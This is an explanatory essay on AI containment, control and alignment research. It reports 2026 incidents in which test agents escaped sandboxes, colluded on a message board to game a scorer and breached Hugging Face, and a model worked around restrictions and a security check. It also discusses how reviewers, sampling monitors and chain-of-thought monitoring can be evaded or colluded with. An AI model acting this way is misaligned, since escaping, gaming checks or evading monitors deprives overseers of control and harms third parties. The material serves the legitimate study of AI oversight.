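Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports Bostrom's view that limits on capability could help in the early stages of development, but that nobody should expect them to hold a superintelligence for long. Carlsmith quotes his prediction that "sooner or later, it will out." Bostrom's main objection, also reported there by Hot Air, is that a superintelligence might trick its gatekeepers into letting it out, because human beings are not secure systems.

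The writer Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, based on speed instead of cunning. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master spent a minute on a message, the prisoner would have nearly two years to prepare the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

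Both arguments assume that the gatekeepers can release the AI. Defenders of containment would therefore keep the people who talk to the AI away from anyone who could release it. They would also rotate staff, restrict the topics, require dry answers, and screen out people who seem easy to manipulate. These rules would make it much harder for the AI to escape simply by persuading someone, and it's unclear how well Vinge's prisoner would do if its masters couldn't release it.

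Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought it paid too little attention to even simpler measures, such as shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. Keeping a system in one building makes this easier, but somebody has to realise when a shutdown is needed.

The best argument for containment as the main strategy is that people can check it. Engineers can search a room for cables and prove some properties of the software that forms the box. Nobody can yet inspect a system's aims in the same way. Containment might also be valuable even if it worked only for a while, because an oracle contained for a year could help with alignment research during that time. Even a misaligned oracle might cooperate, since people would soon replace one that gave useless answers. Russell thought that if superintelligence were known to be a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet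 access and constrained answers rather than a general-purpose agent.

Defenders accept that an oracle would earn less than an unrestricted agent, but they expect a good one to be very valuable to medicine and materials science. They also think governments will have to regulate AI whichever strategy companies prefer, so they don't regard commercial temptation as a problem specific to boxing.

This is a reasonable case, but the staffing rules mostly guard against someone releasing the AI, and its answers can also be dangerous. A scientist who has no power to release the AI can still build what it recommends. If the company follows only the advice that its scientists fully understand, it gives up much of the benefit of asking a superintelligence. If it follows advice that they don't understand, its safety depends on the AI's goals. Containment is therefore most promising for problems whose solutions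 are hard to find but easy to check. Its value depends heavily on how many important problems are like that, which is an open question.

### A proof from computability theory

Alfonseca and colleagues go further than Bostrom. They use computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve, to argue that total containment is impossible in principle.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and every input. Suppose a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

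Suppose someone has a perfect harm-checker. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people. A company could contain an AI by running only what the checker clears.

Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. When that finishes, do something that harms people.

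The first step harms nobody, because T is a computation with no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm causes harm only if it reaches the second step.

| What T does on input I | What HaltHarm does | What a perfect checker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Reaches the second step and does harm | Harmful |
| Runs forever | Never reaches the second step | Harmless |

The checker's report on HaltHarm therefore shows whether T stops on input I. Since T can be any program and I any input, a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

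For example, suppose T tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. T stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on for centuries.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Checking what it might do would then be as hard as checking every possible program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

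### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics is correct, but the paper's title claims much more than the proof shows. The proof is about predicting what a program will do, which isolation doesn't require. The argument even relies on isolation working, since the first step of HaltHarm is harmless only because T can't reach the outside world. The result matters when somebody has to decide which programs to run or which outputs to release.

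Even then, the proof rules out only a checker that works for all possible programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that particular operating systems do what their designers intended.

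Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that such proofs work for narrow classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but would not help with a machine that can run any program and takes the whole world as input. CSER answers that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People can carry out any computation with pencil and paper, after all, but this doesn't make their behaviour unpredictable in principle.

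CSER is right about the logic, but its proposal would be hard to carry out. Today's agents are useful partly because they write and run their own programs. Developers train these systems, so engineers can't predict their behavior just by reading the code. CSER accepts that complex programs can be very hard to predict even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

The busy beaver problem, which the paper also discusses, shows what "undecidable" means for individual cases. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple computer that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, given a fixed number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had the answer only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.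 Mathematicians can make progress case by case, but the amount of work grows without limit, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably expect a superintelligence to be harder to analyse than a five-state machine.

A checker also doesn't have to be perfect to be safe. It can clear the programs it can prove harmless and refuse everything else, including the Goldbach program, so it never lets a harmful program through. The theorem implies that it must refuse some harmless programs too, because a checker that always gave an answer and refused only the harmful programs would be the perfect checker that can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people will, at best, have to accept some small rate of error. But developers can choose to make all the errors refusals of harmless programs, at some loss of usefulness.

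The choice is much easier in the proof than in real life, because HaltHarm contains an explicit instruction to harm people, while a real system has no line of code labeled as harmful. A cautious checker would face serious obstacles that don't come from the halting problem. It would need a definition of harm and an accurate model of the world, and it might refuse nearly everything worth doing.

The same proof also rules out perfect verification of alignment. If the second step of HaltHarm is changed to "start acting against people's interests", a perfect test of whether a program will always act acceptably would again reveal whether T stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to argue that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.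 Anyone who cites computability theory as a reason to choose alignment over containment would have to explain why imperfect evidence is good enough for an AI's aims but not for the barriers around it.

Alfonseca and colleagues are fairly modest about what their result implies. They point out that people run billions of programs without proof that the programs are safe, and that smartphones have not started a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical safety would extend to superintelligence, but say computability theory can't settle the question.

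### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and to work separately from agents on other tasks. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, to see what the model could do.

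The isolation was not total, because the agents needed some outside software for their work. They used their access to this software to get wider internet access and a shared message board. They then got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, a customer's application on another company's cloud platform, and Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

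METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the test. The 1,200 or so agents used the message board to help each other cheat. In their written reasoning, the 700 or so attackers most often said that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would detect it. The investigators found only rare signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

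Hugging Face formed a similar impression. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its report, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" and explored its surroundings with some caution (Fortune, 2026). The difficulty of the test seems to have mattered a lot. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, so when honest methods failed, they tried others.

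People at OpenAI had a chance to stop this much earlier. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand the significance of what the agents were doing. The tests resumed, the agents got out again on 8 July, and no alert led OpenAI to them until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the incident raised doubts about whether test environments and internal safeguards can keep pace with the models. The incident also illustrates the problem with Clegg's remedy. OpenAI could have cut the power at any time during those 11 days, but nobody there knew it needed to.

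OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models' misaligned behaviour and its own failure to apply its usual safeguards to these tests. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises the finding as a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the incident might be the last such warning people get.

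The independent evidence is limited. According to METR, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and nearly all the data they analysed came from 7–13 July. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI's claim that its usual layers of protection would have caught much of the activity rests on tests the company ran itself, after it knew what to look for.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The tests were misconfigured, so the models had not necessarily overcome a properly working barrier.

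### From sandboxes to superintelligence

These incidents don't prove Bostrom's prediction. None of the systems was a superintelligence, and none of the tests came close to sealing an oracle in a room. OpenAI's sandboxes ran on shared infrastructure with some connection to the outside. If a weaker system can escape a particular box, a stronger one with the same inclinations presumably can too, but this doesn't show that it could escape a much more secure box.

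OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still got past it by finding flaws that nobody had known about. This supports the assumption that supervisors cannot foresee every way out, since they failed to do so even for a system well short of superintelligence. A superintelligence should find even more routes that engineers missed, unless the box is so simple that it has few flaws to find.

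Misconfigured tests are evidence of how people build and run boxes, but they provide little evidence of how good a box could be. They still matter because people will also set up the boxes for more capable systems. If each test has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being set up wrongly, a company that runs 1,000 tests has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake. With today's systems, the company can usually investigate and repair the damage. It is much less certain that it could do so after the same mistake with a superintelligence.

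OpenAI's alignment training had also failed, so the incidents don't show that alignment is the more reliable strategy. They do suggest that a system's aims matter once a barrier has failed. Some agents read the message board, recognised that the others were attacking a real company, and refused to take part. Others had similar scruples but dropped them when another agent told them to go ahead. In many of the agents, the aversion to breaking in was too weak to rely on.

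OpenAI responded by tightening its isolation, extending its monitoring and changing how it trains its models, but in September it reported another escape from its network restrictions. It said the work after the July incident had come at significant cost and delayed its most advanced research. Stricter isolation would cost more, and the companies that would have to pay for it are competing with each other.

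## Control of systems that nobody trusts

When OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July 2026, 11 days passed before an alert led the company to the escaped agents. Because containment can fail unnoticed, developers also have to monitor a system while it works and be ready to stop it. Researchers who study control ask how much safety this supervision could provide if the system were working against it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth quotes their definition of control in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). A company controls an AI if the company's safety measures would prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even when the AI is misaligned and deliberately tries to subvert them. Under this definition, the company with the laboratory AI would have to show that the AI couldn't do serious harm even if it tried its hardest.

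The basic idea of supervision is that people or other AI systems review the AI's actions, stop the ones that look suspect, and raise an alarm if necessary. To estimate its safety margin, the company has testers play the part of a misaligned AI and measures how often they get past the reviewers. Many companies already screen their models' traffic for malicious customers, and control extends this screening to the model itself.

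Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, answers no to the title question of *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, but he describes two uses for this kind of supervision. Developers could use models that they haven't aligned well enough to trust, or they could keep supervision as a second safeguard in case a model is less aligned than they think. A company that knowingly runs a model it can't trust needs to know that supervision will work, whereas a second safeguard is worth having even if nobody knows how much it helps.

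Proponents of control focus on "early transformatively useful AIs", the first systems able to change science or the economy on a large scale. They think companies could control these systems without any fundamental research breakthrough. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents, concentrates on scheming because he considers it the main plausible way for these systems to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith similarly wants AIs that couldn't disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place, but could still greatly improve people's ability to deal with what comes next, including through alignment research.

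### Plans that reviewers don't recognise

A reviewer has an easier job than the engineer who builds a box. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The second robber could have thought of any one theft, but there are too many to block in advance. A guard in the gallery only has to recognise a theft while it is happening. Similarly, the people who supervise the laboratory AI don't have to foresee every way it could misuse its budget if they can spot a strange payment when it appears.

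This advantage disappears when reviewers can't tell a bad action from a good one. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty, since an advanced AI might follow a plan that people could not have thought of beforehand or recognised as harmful while it was under way. Like scientists who question an oracle, the laboratory's reviewers must then either refuse whatever they don't understand or take it on trust.

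The problem is less severe for the early systems that proponents have in mind, because weaker systems have fewer such plans available. But some of it may remain. Carlsmith expects AI abilities to be uneven, so a system that is roughly human-level overall could still be far better than its reviewers at something important, such as finding flaws in software.

### Too few checks, or checks that come too late

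Even reviewers who can recognise every bad action will miss the ones they don't check. Skilled reviewers are expensive, so a company might check only a random sample of what its AI does. In Carlsmith's example, the company checks one action in 1,000, and the AI needs five bad actions to escape. Each has a 0.999 chance of going unchecked, so the chance that all five go unchecked is 0.999^5, or about 99.5%.

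More generally, if the company checks a fraction *f* of all actions at random and the AI needs to take *k* bad actions, the chance that the company checks at least one of the bad ones is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of actions checked | AI needs 5 bad actions | AI needs 100 | AI needs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

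Checking a small sample of an AI's actions can work quite well if serious harm takes many steps, but it is nearly useless if a few are enough. To have a 99% chance of checking at least one of five bad actions, the company would have to check about 60% of everything the AI did. The company could instead try to arrange the AI's work so that any serious harm takes many steps.

The formula assumes that reviewers pick actions at random and recognise every bad action they check. Companies can improve on random choice by having a cheap automatic reviewer check every action and flag suspicious ones for the other reviewers, but how much this helps depends on how the automatic reviewer fails. Suppose it misses half of all bad actions. If its misses are independent, five bad actions in a row get past it only about 3% of the time. If it misses half because it can't recognise one kind of misconduct, five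 actions of that kind get past it every time.

Reviews can also come too late. A company that checks one action in 1,000 will probably look at at least one of 1,000 bad actions, but that doesn't help if the AI has finished all of them before anyone reads the result. Carlsmith gives the example of an automatic reviewer that quickly spots a problem and sends it to a human who isn't available until the next morning.

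He considers shortage and delay less fundamental than the problem of recognising a bad plan, because companies can solve much of both by buying more computing power. This seems right if a trustworthy automatic reviewer exists. Control also requires a safe way to respond when misbehaviour is detected. In most cases the company can pause the AI, but Carlsmith points out that an army at war might not dare to switch off a system it depended on, even if it had started to misbehave.

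### Reviewers that might side with the AI

If people are too slow and too few, most of the reviewers will have to be AI systems. Carlsmith borrows a distinction from control research between trusted labour, which developers can assume isn't scheming against them, and untrusted labour. He counts people and weak models such as GPT-4 as trusted. Another copy of the laboratory AI would be untrusted, because whatever is wrong with one copy's aims is probably wrong with the other's.

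If the company uses a weak model as the monitor, that model may be honest but outmatched, like the weaker Guards in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran. A second copy of the laboratory AI could follow the chemistry, but it might let a harmful action through on purpose. The two copies might not need to exchange messages to coordinate this if each could work out what the other was likely to do.

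Developers can try to prevent this by limiting contact between the reviewer and the AI, having trusted reviewers look at the same work, and planting examples of misconduct to see whether the reviewer reports them. Carlsmith thinks such measures could be useful with weaker systems and might hinder even a superintelligence, but he calls relying on them against one "an extremely dicey game". A superintelligence might have ways of cooperating with its reviewer that are as hard to foresee as its ways of escaping, in which case the company would need superhuman help to guard against them.

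Nobody knows how often AI systems would side with each other in this position. The agents in July often cooperated, but none of them was acting as a reviewer, so the incident is only indirect evidence. It does suggest that developers shouldn't assume that similar systems will act independently.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

Reviewers would catch more if they could see why an AI acted as well as what it did. Carlsmith lists the opacity of models' thinking among the main obstacles to supervision. For now, reviewers can partly get around this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models usually write out before they act. Investigators of the July incident learned much of what they know about the agents' motives this way.

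This substitute may not last. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own evaluations, found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with previous models. For most lengths of output, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it is a bad sign for supervision that the more capable model was harder to monitor.

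Developers could make monitoring less reliable by penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of avoiding misconduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats monitoring without rewarding concealment as a separate problem. Even without such penalties, a scheming model would have a motive to make its written reasoning look innocent.

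### How large is the safety margin?

Leike objects that developers can't know how much safety supervision adds unless they can measure the model's full abilities. The added safety depends on how hard it would be for the model to get round the supervision. Companies estimate this by having testers try, for example by training a copy of the model to defeat the safeguards. If the testers fail, the safeguards may be good, but the testers may also have missed the right strategy, or the copy may not have used its full abilities. That last problem is a failure of elicitation, which means getting a system to use its full abilities on a given task.

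Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a company's supervision of its AI, and every one fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 300 failures would happen only about 5% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that its testers succeed less than 1% of the time. But the real AI might be better than the testers. If skill at these attacks works as it does in chess, the Elo formula implies that an attacker 400 points stronger than one who succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time, and one 800 points stronger would succeed about 50% of the time. Another thousand attempts by the same testers would give a more precise estimate of their own success rate, but wouldn't show how much better the AI might be.

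Leike accepts that developers may not have to solve elicitation completely. They need to estimate how well the model could subvert the safeguards, which may be easier than getting it to do excellent work on every task. Subversion is also often easier to score, since a test can be designed so that the model either gets past the safeguard or doesn't. He worries more about vaguer tasks. To hold back a line of research, the laboratory AI could write plausible reports that led nowhere, and the supervisors and testers might not know what very skilful sabotage of this kind would look like.

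Carlsmith sees further problems with testing as systems become more capable. Testers need abilities like those of the system they imitate, so imitating a superintelligence would require superhuman testers, which might themselves be untrusted. Some attacks are also too dangerous to carry out in the real world. A company can sometimes test the steps of an attack separately, so that success at any one of them does no harm, or build an imitation of the real setting. But an imitation is only informative if it copies the features that a superintelligence would exploit, and nobody may know what those are.

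Leike concludes that companies should run monitors as a second safeguard because they are cheap and have almost no downside, but he thinks control alone can't justify using an untrusted model. He would rather developers build something they can trust than "try to imprison a monster". He also wrote that control added little value because there wasn't much misalignment risk yet. The incidents of July 2026 have made that claim out of date, but they don't affect his argument about measurement.

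### What proponents say in reply

One reader suggested giving the AI unfair advantages during the tests. Testers could tell it exactly how the safeguards work, give it many tries, and have human experts help it. If supervision still works, it should work more easily in ordinary use, when the AI has none of these advantages. If supervision fails, testers can remove the advantages one at a time to find out which of them matter, so the company knows what it has to protect.

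This is a good answer for tasks with a clear result, because the extra help can make up for some of the effort that the testers failed to get out of the model, though not for an unknown amount. The handicap in odds chess is informative because many games have shown how many rating points a missing rook is worth. No one has comparable data for a reviewer facing an AI that knows the reviewer's methods. The extra help is also least useful for vague tasks like research sabotage, where testers can't easily tell who won.

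The same reader also argued that if companies are going to race ahead whether or not they have solved alignment, the realistic comparison is between running untrusted systems with supervision and running them without it. In that case, an uncertain safety margin is better than none. The argument is weaker if supervision leads a company to use a system it would otherwise have left switched off.

Wentworth objects to control for a different reason. He thinks most of the danger comes from systems stronger than the early ones, so preventing the early ones from scheming does little to reduce it. According to him, control researchers often say they don't expect their methods to carry over to superintelligence. Shlegeris called Wentworth's argument a reasonable statement of control's main limitations. But he thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worth doing,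 and the argument didn't persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort.

Shlegeris also said that control techniques probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, though he admitted that the phrase is vague. Carlsmith gives some reason to agree, noting that restrictions can be useful without closing every route. If supervision cut the chance of a successful escape from 90% to 40%, some AIs that would have tried to escape might decide to keep running the laboratory.

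However, this kind of benefit depends on the AI's aims. An AI that cared little about its work in the laboratory and didn't mind getting caught might try to escape even at 40%. Control, by definition, has to hold whatever the AI's aims are, so supervision that only lowers the odds doesn't qualify. Supervisors of moderately superintelligent systems would probably rely partly on the AI's aims being tolerable, and the safeguards would make up for imperfect alignment instead of replacing it.

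Another participant in the same discussion worried that methods for getting useful research out of scheming AIs would speed up superintelligence research at least as much as alignment research. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost any plan that doesn't include a pause in development. He added that control isn't a complete plan and isn't presented as one. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found that they disagreed about whether scheming in early systems is likely and hard to fix, but that neither had argued it out.

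### Monitoring at OpenAI

By late 2026 OpenAI was supervising its most capable models on a large scale, partly in response to the July incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the company's figures from August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. It expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

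The sampling problem is much worse if companies have only enough computing to check one action in 1,000. OpenAI's figure suggests that with about a fifth more computing, a company can run at least a first automatic check on nearly everything its most sensitive systems do. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026), OpenAI says that by October it was monitoring every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Broad coverage means companies don't have to rely on a small sample, but what human reviewers see still depends on how good the first check is.

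OpenAI then tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded activity from the July incident. The new monitors sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in.

The replay is encouraging, but it was a fairly easy test. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI had also improved the monitors after learning what the agents did, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to a monitor. A replay also couldn't test how the people receiving the alert would have responded. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (2026),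 OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

We can learn little from the July incident about how well monitors work, because OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on those tests. It had relied on the sandbox instead.

During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today adds that staff could investigate while the run was still under way. Isolation had failed again, but this time supervision caught the failure. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it strengthened its safeguards.

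OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of staff deciding to intervene. Most of the delay therefore comes before that decision. If an alert and its review each took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allowed in August, the model would stop about an hour after a concern came to light. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents needed about 13 hours for much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems. An hour might be too long for a system that works much faster, or for harm that no one can undo.

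According to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* (2026), OpenAI also let analysts from METR and Redwood Research test its safety systems for three weeks, and they found a number of weaknesses. Proponents of control can fairly say that testing should work this way, since OpenAI can now repair those weaknesses. But the result also fits Leike's objection, because it doesn't show how many weaknesses a more capable attacker would have found in the same time.

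In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledged some of these limits. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, and some serious failures may be too rare to turn up in ordinary use. To look for these failures, OpenAI has AI auditors use a lot of computing power trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, which also lets the company check whether its safeguards would respond. The company mentions one agent that switched off security alerts because it had misunderstood a user's request not to send messages. The agent doesn't seem to have been scheming, but supervisors need those alerts whether an agent disables them deliberately or by mistake.

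OpenAI combines supervision with other safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) prioritizes sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff start using a model. These safeguards partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. In September, monitoring compensated for a gap in the isolation, and the isolation presumably limited what the model could reach before anyone stopped it.

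None of this yet tests control as its proponents define it, which requires safeguards to hold against a system that is trying to defeat them. The agents in July seem to have hidden little, so the monitors in the replay were mostly looking for open misconduct. A capable scheming model would try to avoid doing anything the monitors could detect, so a week without detected misconduct would not show whether the model was harmless or waiting to act.

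## Why alignment research has been pursued

Supervisors who can't tell a harmless AI from one that is waiting for a chance to do harm have to restrict both. A company with good reason to trust its AI could lift many of these restrictions, so alignment is attractive even to people who think containment and control could work.

### What a trustworthy system would be worth

With an aligned AI, the laboratory could run experiments that nobody on its staff fully understood. But giving the AI wide access pays only if the company is right to trust it. Suppose that an AI with limited access is worth 2 to the company whatever its aims are. With wide access it is worth 10 if it is aligned and costs 100 if it is misaligned. If *p* is the probability that it is misaligned, wide access is the better choice when

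10(1 − p) − 100p > 2,

which means when *p* is below about 7%. If a misaligned AI could cost the company 10,000 instead, *p* would have to be below about 0.08%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company needs stronger evidence of alignment as it gives an AI more power. It isn't enough for the AI to be aligned if nobody can tell.

Alignment also has the advantage that an AI keeps its aims when it is copied outside the company that built it, where the company's containment and monitoring systems no longer apply. This matters if someone steals the AI, or if the company releases it as an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI security company Gray Swan, as saying that anyone hosting an open-weight model wants to know that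 "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

But copying an AI also copies its flaws. Unlike a thousand human laboratory directors, a thousand copies of one AI have the same faults and could all fail in the same unusual situation. New owners can also retrain a model. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites a biologist who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful with dangerous requests. So an AI's good aims protect people in unsupervised settings only if nobody there wants to change them.

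Alignment may also cost less than control. Supervision uses computing power for as long as the AI runs (about a fifth extra, by OpenAI's estimate), and it may need better reviewers as the capability gap widens. Developers pay for alignment training once per model, and every copy inherits the result. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike calls alignment the more "holistic and sustainable solution". However, each new model needs its own training and tests, and OpenAI accepts that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next. Alignment could turn out to be the more expensive strategy if checking a superintelligence's aims takes more work than watching what it does, and nobody has enough experience to know whether it will.

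Finally, an aligned AI could help people align its successors, which was the idea behind OpenAI's former Superalignment project. Leike suggests control might start this process. A supervised AI could research better control techniques, which would let developers trust a somewhat more capable system with alignment research.

The danger is that developers might trust an AI with this work too early. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models), quotes the company's warning that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about their experiments. OpenAI adds that this could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. The safety measures for later models would then depend on corrupted research. A misaligned AI could do wider damage in alignment research than in chemistry, because it could pass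 its faults on to every system that followed.

### How motivation came first

Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that designing a machine's goals was the main way to make it safe. His criticism of the habit of imagining an AI as an opponent was an early form of the non-adversarial principle. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought similar ideas to a much larger audience.

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that AI researchers had made a basic mistake by building machines that pursue whatever fixed objective people give them. He proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but that start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. If an AI running a laboratory experiment is certain that finishing it is right, a person reaching for the off-switch is an obstacle. If the AI thinks it may have misunderstood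 what people want, the person's action is evidence that it has, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that the danger was real because she expected a machine with general intelligence to also have common sense and social judgement. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies only that such a machine might lack them.

The methods that companies now use grew out of language models. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself. Language models start by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which describes what people value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former alignment researcher, says that this gives them a "fairly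 innate" grasp of human values. Developers no longer have to explain from scratch what "harmless" means, but a model that understands human values may still not act on them.

To get from understanding to behaviour, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Paul Christiano and others developed from the mid-2010s. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. If two answers have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A is

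P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)).

This has the same form as the Elo formula for rating chess players, but it compares answers. People are expected to prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. The method made chatbots much more polite, but it can also reward a false laboratory report if the evaluators don't recognise that it is false.

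Companies have therefore added written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI trains its models on many examples of how the principles apply, hoping the models will develop judgement that carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer.

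### How well alignment works now

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that training can greatly reduce covert actions by AI models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of rules against deception and covert action, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

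That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and it carried over to unfamiliar tests. But a few serious failures remained, and the trained models were more likely to notice that they were being tested. Covert actions are also only a stand-in for scheming, because the researchers could count how often a model hid something but couldn't tell whether it had a long-term plan.

New abilities can also produce failures that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed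 the benchmark and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions so that it could post publicly. In another, it worked around a security check and told the user it had done so.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to do better. It also changed its monitoring to look at a whole course of action, because steps that seem acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged that everything they missed was minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

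This is a good example of a developer correcting a model. But OpenAI published the example on 20 July 2026, the day after it found the Hugging Face agents, which it had been testing without misalignment monitors. The company had learned how to make one persistent model safer but hadn't yet applied those methods everywhere.

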